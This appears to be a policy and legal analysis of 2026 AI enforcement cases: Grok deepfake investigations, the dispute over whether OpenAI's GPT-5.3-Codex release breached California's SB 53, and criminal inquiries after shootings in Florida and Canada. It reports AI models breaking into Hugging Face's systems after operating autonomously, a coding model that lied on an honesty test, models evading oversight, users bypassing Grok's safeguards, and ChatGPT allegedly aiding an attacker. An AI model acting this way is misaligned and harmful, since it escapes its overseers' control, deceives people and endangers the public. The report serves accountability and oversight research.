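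The act does not fully cover Grok as a standalone service. In an update on 3 February, Ofcom (2026) said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by that service. The act's main duties apply to content that users share with each other or find through a search, and a private exchange with a chatbot may involve neither. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, opened its own investigation that day into whether X and xAI had processed personal data lawfully. This investigation covers Grok's development as well as its use, so it may include conduct that Ofcom cannot investigate.

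As well as using information from X, Ofcom planned an audit for February and March in which its researchers would test X and Grok with their own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert. On 14 October, Ofcom announced that it had moved on to deciding whether X had broken the law. If it finds a breach, it must issue a provisional decision and give X a chance to respond before making a final one.

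The European Commission opened its case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok belonged in the reports because it is either part of X or a related system. If the Commission disagreed, a platform could avoid assessing a risky AI product by treating it as a separate service.

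That decision may be several years away. In a case about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, the Commission opened proceedings in April 2024 and published preliminary findings only on 3 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). At the same pace, it would publish preliminary findings on Grok in the second half of 2028, though the Grok case may well be simpler.

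The French case is criminal and covers alleged abuse of X's algorithms and Holocaust denial by Grok, as well as Grok's images. Police searched X's Paris office on 3 February with help from Europol, the EU's police agency, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026). Musk did not attend questioning on 20 April. On 7 May, prosecutors handed the case to investigating judges and asked them to place Musk, former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). Formal investigation comes before any trial and does not establish guilt. In late August, Johanna Brousse, a senior Paris prosecutor, was still calling for judges to place Musk under formal investigation, according to Noude's *Elon Musk* (2026).

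| Authority | Power | Maximum penalty | Position in December 2026 | Source for the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | Online Safety Act | £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater; a court can also order internet providers to block a site | In its decision phase since October | Ofcom |
| European Commission | Digital Services Act | 6% of worldwide annual turnover | Undecided | European Commission |
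| Paris prosecutors and judges | French criminal law | Two years in prison and a €60,000 fine for the deepfake offence; other alleged offences have their own penalties | With investigating judges since May; no trial | itmania.hu |

The French fine would be trivial for SpaceX, while Ofcom and the Commission can threaten the company with much larger losses. But France is the only one of the three jurisdictions where an individual could go to prison as a result of the current case.

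### New laws

Legislators sometimes moved faster than the regulators. From 6 February, Britain made it illegal to create an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to ask for one, which partly closed the legal gap between creating such images and sharing them. In the United States, the Senate unanimously passed the DEFIANCE Act on 13 January. The bill would let victims sue the people who make or distribute sexual deepfakes of them, but it still needed House approval, and a similar bill had stalled there in 2024.

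The EU banned "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into nude images, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Legislators added the ban to the AI Act through an amendment that took effect in July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, before the Commission had decided the Grok case under the older law.

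Vergnolle doubts that adding new provisions is better than vigorously enforcing existing ones. The criticism is fair in X's case, since the Digital Services Act already required it to manage these risks. But that act's duty to assess such risks falls on very large platforms, and many nudification apps are small. Under a direct ban, the regulator also doesn't have to argue about whether a company's risk assessment was good enough. The ban will achieve little, though, if cases under it take as long as the one against X.

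### Why xAI changed Grok

California's letter cannot have caused the main restriction, because X had announced it by the day before. Bonta's announcement on 14 January may have contributed, but Ofcom's actions fit the dates better. Grok's limit on free users came on the day of Ofcom's first deadline, and the broader restriction came within three days of Ofcom opening its formal investigation. By then, Britain was also considering a ban on X. PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* reported that Musk accused the UK of wanting to suppress free speech.

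Publicity was growing over the same days, so we cannot separate its effect from the law's by the dates alone. The geographical limit on the restriction is better evidence, because xAI promised to block the images where they were illegal. A company that mainly wanted to repair its reputation would have had good reason to block them everywhere. This suggests that legal risk had a large influence, although publicity helped create that risk by prompting officials to act.

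The evidence that app stores pressured xAI is weaker. The Markup reported that legislators and campaigners called on Apple and Google to remove Grok while its downloads were rising. Removal would have cut xAI off from many new users, so even a private warning could have been effective, but the public calls do not show that either company gave one. The attorneys general had some direct contact with xAI. Pennsylvania Attorney General Dave Sunday was "encouraged by xAI's willingness to meet", Legal Reader reported, though the meetings appear to have taken place after the first restrictions.

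After the restrictions took effect, Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images even when users said that the people in them had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, and guides to bypassing the restrictions were circulating publicly. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026), which reported Wired's findings, added that SpaceX had estimated its legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million in a filing for its stock market listing. In July, xAI sued a user it accused of bypassing Grok's safeguards to make illegal images, according to Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026). The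 lawsuit met one of the attorneys general's demands and supported the company's argument that users were to blame.

Age checks show the clearest link between an investigation and a change at X. Ofcom found that some users who had not verified their age could still see pornography on X. The company then changed its systems to block pornography for those users. In October, Ofcom dropped the issue from its main investigation, though it continues to monitor the checks.

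## The complaint that GPT-5.3-Codex broke California's AI safety law

On 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs software. By 10 February the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, had publicly accused OpenAI of breaking the law by deploying the model without safeguards that the company's *Preparedness Framework* required. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) described the case as a possible first test of the statute. The dispute depends on the meaning of a few words in one table of the framework, and no court has interpreted them.

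### What the statute requires

*California SB 53* (2025) covers developers of models that take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lists ten subjects that the framework must address. They include the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the safeguards the company will then apply, the use of outside evaluators, and the risk that a model used inside the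 company will evade oversight. Each company sets its own thresholds and chooses its own safeguards, and the state can penalise it for not following its framework.

Before or at the moment it deploys a new frontier model, or a substantially modified one, the developer must publish a transparency report. A large developer's report must summarise:

- its assessments of catastrophic risk under the framework, and their results;
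- how far outside evaluators took part;
- what else it did to meet the framework's requirements for that model.

A system card can serve as this report. The company may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Separate provisions require developers to report critical safety incidents.

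A company must review its framework at least once a year and may change it at any time, even to weaken it. If the change is material, the company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement is exempt if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. Because the exemption covers only statements, it may protect a company that sincerely misreads its own framework from the charge that it misled the public, but not from the charge that it failed to follow the framework.

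The penalty depends on severity and can reach $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue for it, so the Midas Project's complaint is a public accusation with no legal effect of its own.

### The accusation and OpenAI's reply

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the model passed OpenAI's thresholds on all three of the company's cyber benchmarks. It succeeded in 80% of the scenarios in a benchmark of attacks on simulated networks, compared with 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model was High, but treated it as High as a precaution because it could not rule this out.

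If a model is rated High for cybersecurity, the framework requires OpenAI to secure it against theft and prevent outsiders from misusing it. Before deploying the model on a large scale inside the company, OpenAI must also have safeguards against misalignment, which means a model acting against its developers' intentions. These safeguards are required because a model with strong hacking skills might get past the systems that OpenAI uses to contain and monitor it. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI lacked adequate safeguards against misalignment.

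The best evidence for the allegation comes from OpenAI. The company was monitoring its employees' use of Codex, but it reviewed that use only afterwards and could not intervene in real time. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that this monitoring did not prevent harm "in the way that would be adequate for a Safeguards Report", the document in which the company explains why its protections are sufficient. That makes it hard for OpenAI to argue that it had the safeguards anyway.

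OpenAI argued that it had not needed the safeguards. In a note in the system card, it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require them only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. A spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy and that OpenAI was confident it was complying with SB 53.

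### Testing the two readings

OpenAI's framework lists the risks and safeguards for High cyber capability in separate columns. The risk column describes how a model could help attackers on a large scale. It adds that, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model that could bypass OpenAI's own controls might undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk. The safeguards column does not mention autonomy, and its instruction for large-scale internal deployment is "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment".

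OpenAI reads the two columns together: the safeguards exist to address the risk listed beside them, and the risk of a model escaping control depends on its autonomy. The heading of the safeguards column, "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", gives this reading some support. It also makes practical sense, since a model that loses track of a plan after a few steps is unlikely to sabotage a research laboratory, however good it is at finding software flaws.

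The wording of the safeguards column favors the Midas Project. OpenAI limited the misuse safeguards to external deployment and the misalignment safeguards to large-scale internal deployment. It could have added the condition "if the model also has long-range autonomy" in the same place.

A second table in the framework makes OpenAI's reading harder to defend. It covers research categories, which are capabilities that OpenAI studies but does not yet track formally. For one of these, long-range autonomy, the listed response is to require a misalignment safeguards report if the model is also High or Critical in any tracked category, which includes cybersecurity. If the cyber entry also applied only to autonomous models, it would largely repeat this rule. The two tables fit together better if High cyber capability triggers the safeguards on its own, while the other tracked categories trigger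 them only in combination with autonomy. OpenAI could reply that the second table lists only "potential" responses, so the cyber entry would still add a firm commitment.

The framework's appendix on misalignment lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims that OpenAI could make to show that its safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI can therefore meet the requirement by proving that a model lacks autonomy. On OpenAI's reading, the requirement would not apply to such a model at all. The difference matters because a safeguards report needs evidence, and OpenAI had little good evidence about autonomy.

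However, a careful reader with no stake in the dispute had found the passage unclear before OpenAI called it ambiguous in 2026. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 review on the forum LessWrong, listed misalignment safeguards among the consequences of High cyber capability but added "probably", and called the relationship with long-range autonomy "confusing". Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote after the release that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. On the text alone, the Midas Project has the better reading.

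### Whether GPT-5.3-Codex was autonomous

If a court accepted OpenAI's reading, it would still have to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. The framework defines this as the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions without human direction, sufficient for something like a High-level cyberattack. OpenAI admitted in the system card that it had no robust tests for this. It relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, and on the judgment of its own experts.

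Outside testing gives OpenAI some support. Irregular, a security laboratory, ran GPT-5.3-Codex through multi-stage attack scenarios. Its *Model Evaluation* reports that the model completed none of them from start to finish and struggled to adapt when its early assumptions were wrong. But the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. The Midas Project also pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had topped rankings for autonomous task completion. None of this shows whether GPT-5.3-Codex could carry out a whole attack without direction.

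OpenAI also treated the two uncertainties differently. It rated the model High for cybersecurity because it could not rule out that capability, but considered the misalignment safeguards unnecessary because it did not yet have evidence of autonomy. The two capabilities overlap. A model can reach the High threshold by automating a complete cyber operation against a reasonably well-defended target, and OpenAI wrote that it could not rule this out either. A model that could do this would come close to meeting the definition of long-range autonomy. OpenAI's position is still possible, because a model can also reach High by finding and exploiting flaws automatically. But if OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy, it would probably have needed the safeguards on its own reading.

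### What a court would have to decide

A judge would first have to decide whether the *Preparedness Framework* was legally binding in February. SB 53 had required a published framework since 1 January, but OpenAI did not publish the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it now uses for its regulatory obligations, until May. If the *Preparedness Framework* did not meet the requirement in February, OpenAI would have to identify another published document that did. In its replies to Nolan, the company disputed the meaning of the *Preparedness Framework* but did not argue that it was free to ignore the document.

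SB 53 does not specify who interprets a company's framework. OpenAI could ask the court to accept any reasonable interpretation by the company, since its staff wrote the document and understand the technology. Courts sometimes defer in this way to government agencies that interpret their own regulations, but a company facing a penalty has an interest in choosing an interpretation that avoids it. If the company's interpretation always prevailed, the duty to comply would barely constrain it.

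Contract law offers a different approach. Under section 1654 of California's Civil Code, a court that cannot otherwise resolve an uncertainty in a contract interprets it against the party that caused it. A framework isn't a contract, but the reasoning fits, because only OpenAI could have made the passage clearer. OpenAI could respond that courts should not impose penalties under unclear rules, but that objection is usually weaker when the company raising it wrote the rule.

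OpenAI might also argue that it followed the framework because its leadership approved the model. The framework lets the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, make the final decision on deployment, "including accepting any residual risks". But if approval were enough, executives could waive any safeguard and still comply. A court would more likely read the clause as allowing them to accept the risk that remains once the required safeguards are in place.

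The note in the system card may also have changed the framework. If it only explained what the framework already meant, OpenAI had nothing to amend. But if it added a new condition, the company would have had until 7 March to publish the modified framework with a justification. The note alone probably would not have been enough, since SB 53 requires the company to publish the modified framework itself, clearly and conspicuously.

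Even a proper amendment on 5 February might have been too late. The disputed safeguards apply to large-scale use inside OpenAI, which can begin well before a public release. A court would need to know how many employees were using GPT-5.3-Codex in January and for what. It would also have to decide what "large-scale" means, because the framework doesn't define it. OpenAI's internal records would show how employees used the model, and its confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services might help.

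OpenAI could probably have avoided the dispute by publishing a one-sentence amendment before employees began using the model widely. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. A company can choose its own plan and change it, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

The attorney general could also bring a false-statement claim, though it would be weaker. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to the system card that the High rating was "activating the associated safeguards", which a reader could take to mean all the safeguards. But OpenAI disclosed its interpretation and the limits of its monitoring later in the same document, which would help it show good faith.

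### What a violation would cost

SB 53 sets the penalty per violation but does not explain how to count violations. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, put the company's annualised revenue for 2025 at more than $20 billion. The table compares the maximum penalty with revenue of exactly $20 billion.

| How a court might count | Violations | Maximum penalty | Share of annual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
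| One failure to apply the misalignment safeguards | 1 | $1 million | 0.005% |
| That failure, one misleading statement and one deficient transparency report | 3 | $3 million | 0.015% |
| One violation a day for 30 days | 30 | $30 million | 0.15% |
| One violation a day for 300 days | 300 | $300 million | 1.5% |

At that rate, OpenAI takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. Counting each day as a separate violation would increase the penalty, but the statute ties the amount to severity and does not mention days. Legislatures that want daily penalties usually say so explicitly. A court might instead count each model that OpenAI deployed internally without the safeguards, but the total would still be under $10 million.

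In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, Gallagher argues that a maximum fine of $1 million does little to deter a company valued at $730 billion. That is a fair point about the fine, but a lawsuit would also force OpenAI to hand over test results and internal messages about the release, which the company might find more damaging than the fine. An honest mistake about unclear wording would probably not lead to the maximum fine.

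### No public enforcement and no new wording

California has not publicly enforced SB 53 over GPT-5.3-Codex. In February, the attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation, so a confidential one may exist. Bonta's November lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach does not cite SB 53 on its cover, but the California Department of Justice alleges in the complaint that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". A violation of SB 53 could support the department's unfair-competition claim. That claim also allows the court to issue an injunction, whereas SB 53's penalty section provides only for monetary penalties.

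OpenAI promised in the system card to make its intended meaning "more explicit in future versions" of the framework. Six months later, it was still preparing the next version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI does not appear to have published a corrected passage by December. Meanwhile, the same wording applied to more models. OpenAI's March system card, *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, introduced the company's first general-purpose model with protections for High cyber capability.

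The argument about autonomy also became harder to defend. In July, two newer OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems after operating independently for days, as Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*. Johnston argued that the models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. GPT-5.3-Codex was not involved, so the breach is not evidence about that model. But if the newer models were autonomous, OpenAI needed misalignment safeguards for them under either reading of the framework.

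### The second complaint

In September, the Midas Project made a simpler accusation, that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times. OpenAI promises in its *Frontier Governance Framework* to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained no such tiers.

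OpenAI again said it was confident it complied. The company had assessed the models under the *Preparedness Framework*, which it told Forlini remained the foundation of its approach. It said the newer document explained how its practices matched specific regulatory requirements.

This complaint would be easier to prove because anyone can check whether a system card contains a tier. OpenAI may have assigned tiers internally without publishing them, but SB 53 would then have required it to summarise the results when it deployed each model. If it assigned no tiers, it broke its own framework. OpenAI could argue that the cyber assessment it published was an adequate summary even without a tier. That defence is weaker for loss of control, because the *Preparedness Framework* has no category for it and the Midas Project says OpenAI published no equivalent assessment. If a court found three violations,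 the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

### Why safety commitments remain ambiguous

A safety framework has to set rules for capabilities that nobody can yet measure well. OpenAI made long-range autonomy important to its safeguards before it had a reliable test for that capability. Terms such as "large-scale" and "sufficiently minimize" also leave room for judgment. Months before the dispute, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) argued in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* that the framework did not commit the company to any particular protective practice. A court that interpreted every unclear term in OpenAI's favor would come close to the same conclusion.

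Even a precise limit can be hard to enforce if the company can dispute which models the limit covers. Gallagher writes that in August 2025, xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time. The company argued that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. SB 53 had not yet taken effect, but a company could make the same argument under the law today.

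Google's framework calls for new tests when an update brings a "material increase in performance". In February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini models. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a benchmark of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied, then later added that it had run further safety tests. A week afterwards, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a new model card, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the newer model. Google has not confirmed this, but an increase that large looks material whichever model produced it.

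Companies also have a commercial reason to release a model when its capabilities are in doubt. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy, wrote that its original version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not believe this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. Still, even an honest expert may find it easier to conclude that a model lacks autonomy when the opposite conclusion would delay a product.

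Gallagher proposes that independent bodies should write the standards, as they do for company accounts, with the government overseeing them. Gallagher also reports the policy analyst Dean Ball's view that SB 53's flexibility may be a strength, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to define the best practices. Ball's argument is persuasive for the choice of safeguards, but it doesn't justify letting a company leave unclear what triggers them. OpenAI could have named the autonomy test, the score that would require action and the person who would decide a doubtful case, and updated all three as its methods improved.

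## Criminal investigations after shootings in Florida and Canada

SB 53 concerns catastrophic risks, so it is of little use when one person plans a shooting while using a chatbot. After two such shootings, Florida opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI, and Canadian ministers pressed the company to change its rule for alerting the police.

### Florida's investigation

On 17 April 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. On 9 April 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced an inquiry into OpenAI's possible role, after revelations that the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, had used ChatGPT before the attack (WFSU, 2026). Uthmeier made it a criminal investigation on 21 April, after state prosecutors had read Ikner's chat logs.

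The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Uthmeier alleges ChatGPT told Ikner what type of gun to use, which ammunition went with it and whether the gun would be useful at short range. Ikner also allegedly asked when the campus was busiest, how Florida punishes school shooters and how many victims it takes to attract media attention, according to *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (Perry, 2026). Both accounts come from the attorney general. The order of the questions matters because many hunters ask about ammunition, but few people ask how many victims would make the news.

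The first subpoenas mainly covered OpenAI's rules, demanding all policies and internal training materials from March 2024 to April 2026 on users who threaten themselves or others and on reporting crimes to the police, with the date of every change. They also demanded organization charts and staff lists for three dates, the last of which was the day of the shooting, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026). The published list includes neither safety tests nor executives' messages, which would be better evidence of what the company knew, but prosecutors could use the charts to decide whom to question. By 8 September, investigators were examining what executives knew about the chatbot's behavior, and Uthmeier expected to issue more subpoenas within about a week, according to FOX 13 News'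 *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes* (2026).

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT bears any responsibility for the attack. In a separate civil suit over the shooting, the company argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

Uthmeier has since extended the investigation to the 2026 killing of two University of South Florida doctoral students, and in June he filed a civil lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman. As of early December, Florida does not appear to have charged OpenAI or any of its employees.

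### Whose act and whose knowledge

Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers, explains that most crimes require both a wrongful act and a guilty state of mind. ChatGPT is not a legal person and cannot commit a crime, so prosecutors would have to find both in the people who built, released or supervised it.

Under federal law, a company is guilty of a crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The Supreme Court established this in 1909, in a case about a railroad that paid illegal rebates to favored customers. Some states also require that a senior manager was involved.

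Either rule is hard to apply when several people each know part of the story. For example, an engineer at an AI company might find that a model gives tactical advice to violent users, but a vice president who never saw the engineer's report might approve the model's release. Prosecutors would much prefer to find one person who knew about the problem and had the authority to fix it.

Courts might one day treat a chatbot like an employee, so that its answers counted as the company's acts. A Canadian tribunal came close in 2024, when it held Air Canada responsible for a chatbot that had misinformed a customer about bereavement fares. But that was a civil negligence claim, which did not require proof of a guilty mind. Even if a criminal court attributed ChatGPT's words to OpenAI, it would still need a way to decide what ChatGPT intended, or whose intention to use instead.

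### Aiding and abetting

Uthmeier's announcement relied on the rule that anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime is as responsible as the person who commits it. This theory gives prosecutors a large advantage because an accomplice can be guilty even if the crime would have happened anyway. Florida would therefore not have to prove that Ikner needed ChatGPT's help.

The difficulty is intent, because Florida's standard jury instruction requires jurors to decide whether the defendant consciously intended the crime to take place. If a shop assistant tells a customer which cartridges fit a rifle and the customer then commits murder, the assistant has helped but is not an accomplice without having intended the murder.

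Uthmeier said that if ChatGPT were a person, it would face a murder charge. That may be true, because a person who answered all of Ikner's alleged questions would probably have understood the plan, and a jury could infer from the answers that this person wanted to help. But there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI read the conversation before the attack.

Prosecutors could reply that OpenAI chose how ChatGPT would behave. Uthmeier said in The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) that the corporation "designed it, trained it, and collected the subscription". Prosecutors could also point to Backpage, a classified advertising site whose executives went to trial for promoting prostitution. Its staff edited advertisements to hide the sale of sex and coached advertisers on getting around the site's own rules. Just Security infers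 from the case that detailed, tailored help is evidence of intent, and ChatGPT's alleged answers were tailored to Ikner.

But at Backpage, people did the tailoring and knew its purpose. OpenAI's position is closer to that of FedEx, which the Justice Department indicted in 2014 for shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies. FedEx had allegedly received repeated warnings, but it gave the pharmacies the same service as its other customers. The department dropped the charges four days into the trial. California courts made a similar distinction in *People v. Lauria* (1967), about a man who ran a telephone answering service and knew that some of his clients were prostitutes. He gave them no special advantages, and the court held that knowledge without intent to further the crime was not enough, according to the Daily Journal.

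OpenAI could also argue that it forbids customers to plan violence and has commercial reasons to prevent it. The aiding-and-abetting theory will probably fail unless Florida finds something like Backpage's editing, such as an instruction to ignore attack planning because violent users were profitable.

### Recklessness

Recklessness and negligence are more plausible charges, according to legal experts in AFP's *Can ChatGPT be charged in a murder?* (2026). Neither requires proof that anyone at OpenAI wanted a shooting, though recklessness requires proof that someone knew of a serious risk and consciously ignored it. Such charges are often misdemeanors, AFP reported, although manslaughter by culpable negligence is a felony in Florida.

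Causation is again a problem for a homicide charge of this kind, because prosecutors would have to prove that OpenAI's conduct contributed to the deaths even though Ikner's alleged decision to shoot came in between. OpenAI could argue that anyone can find out which ammunition fits a gun. The question about when the campus was busiest is more promising for Florida. If the logs showed that the gunman changed the time of the attack after ChatGPT answered, prosecutors could argue that the answer put particular people in danger.

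Past cases show how much evidence of recklessness a jury may want. Indiana prosecuted Ford after three people died in a Pinto whose fuel tank caught fire. Prosecutors argued that executives had known about the defect and put cost first, but the jury acquitted the company. After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, prosecutors charged the backup driver but found no basis for charging the company. But a California jury convicted Marjorie Knoller of murder after her two dogs killed a neighbor. The dogs had been involved in about 30 earlier incidents, and Knoller had ignored repeated advice to muzzle and train them.

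An equivalent case against OpenAI would require records showing that earlier users had planned violence with ChatGPT, that staff had warned about it, and that executives had rejected a workable safeguard. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told AFP that a conviction without such internal documents was theoretically possible but would be difficult.

The documents would also have to predate the shooting. OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account in June 2025, two months after the Florida State attack, so that episode is not evidence of what the company knew in April. It is more relevant to the 2026 University of South Florida killings. But the suspect in that case allegedly asked about disposing of a body, and if that question came after the killings, ChatGPT's answer cannot have contributed to them.

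### The proposed Florida offences

On 8 September 2026, Uthmeier proposed new criminal offenses for companies whose AI systems take part in criminal activity. Any company that owns, controls or distributes such a system could face penalties including fines, payments to victims, a court-appointed monitor and suspension of business in Florida, according to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*. Legislators cannot consider the proposal before March 2027 unless Florida calls a special session.

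Uthmeier said there was "nothing new" about corporate criminal liability when he opened the criminal investigation, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Florida launches criminal investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*. The proposal does not contradict that, but it suggests his office doubts whether existing crimes apply to a chatbot. Prosecutors could not use a new law in the current case, because the US Constitution bars states from applying new crimes to past conduct.

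The Capitolist reported that Uthmeier's office did not publish a draft of the law or specify what a company would have to know or intend to be guilty. The law's effect would depend almost entirely on that requirement. A law that required proof of intent would add little to the existing rule on accomplices. If prosecutors did not have to prove any state of mind, a company could be guilty because one determined user had tricked its well-protected model, and so could a small business that merely used the model for customer service. An offence of recklessly failing to use reasonable safeguards would be a sensible middle course, though courts would still have to decide which safeguards were reasonable for models that change every few months.

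### What OpenAI knew before Tumbler Ridge

Police allege that on 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, before taking her own life, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI's automated system had flagged her account in June 2025, and human reviewers had examined it.

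The reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not report it. The company later said the case had not met its threshold for reporting, and confirmed to CP24 (2026) that staff had considered a referral. According to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a summary by the law firm Edelson, the Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and that some wanted to contact the police.

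O'Leary told the Canadian government that the attacker had evaded the ban by opening a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after the attacker's name became public. OpenAI already had a system for finding banned users who returned, but it had missed the second account.

*Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), a law journal article, concludes that OpenAI's silence violated no Canadian law and would have violated no American law if the events had taken place in the United States. Canadian ministers therefore had no existing reporting duty to enforce.

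### What ministers demanded and what changed

Four federal ministers, including the minister for AI, Evan Solomon, met OpenAI on 24 February. The company offered no substantial new safety measures at the meeting, according to *Closing the Reporting Gap*. The government threatened to legislate unless OpenAI made changes, The Logic reported. Two days after the meeting, OpenAI sent Solomon a letter with a list of commitments:

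- direct points of contact with Canadian police, which the ministers had requested;
- better detection of banned users who open new accounts;
- periodic reviews of the thresholds at which its automated systems flag a conversation;
- further work with the government and experts on its criteria for alerting the police.

On 5 March, Solomon announced that Altman had agreed to take several further actions he had asked for, according to AInauten's *Canadian government says OpenAI will take further steps to strengthen safety protocols*.

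The most important change came from OpenAI rather than the ministers. O'Leary wrote that the company had worked with mental health, behavioral and law enforcement experts "several months ago" to refine its criteria, which probably means before the shooting. OpenAI now accepts that a user may be about to commit violence without telling ChatGPT the target, means and timing. The risk must still be imminent and credible, but reviewers can infer it from less complete evidence, so OpenAI says it would now refer the attacker's first account.

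If OpenAI had relaxed its criteria by the end of 2025 and then rechecked recent account bans for violence, it might have told the police about the attacker before February. O'Leary did not mention or promise such a check in the letter.

The ministers also negotiated without knowing much about the conversations. In September, Mother Jones published details of what the attacker had allegedly discussed with ChatGPT. Solomon said he had not been aware of the extent of the interactions, according to The Canadian Press' *AI minister not aware of specifics* (2026). Media reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the attacker. If true, this would make the case much more like Florida's. The February commitments mostly concerned when OpenAI should call the police. They included less about how the model should respond to someone planning an attack, beyond a promise to improve its efforts to calm users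 and direct them to local help.

### The privacy objection

A lower threshold for reporting users to the police would expose more innocent people to investigation. Suppose that 500 million people use a chatbot and 500 of them are planning an attack. A system that caught 90% of the planners and wrongly flagged one in 10,000 other users would report 450 planners and about 50,000 innocent people, so fewer than 1% of its reports would be correct. The innocent might include novelists, people with intrusive thoughts and teenagers making bad jokes. Armed officers would go to some of their homes. Others might stop describing violent thoughts to a chatbot that could have directed them to help.

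Voluntary reports to police can also bypass the limits on what police may demand. OpenAI (2026) discloses user data to governments only in response to valid legal process or in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. In the second half of 2025, it received 10 emergency requests from governments and disclosed data in response to one. If the company reported users on much weaker evidence than it demands from police, officers could receive private conversations that they had no power to obtain.

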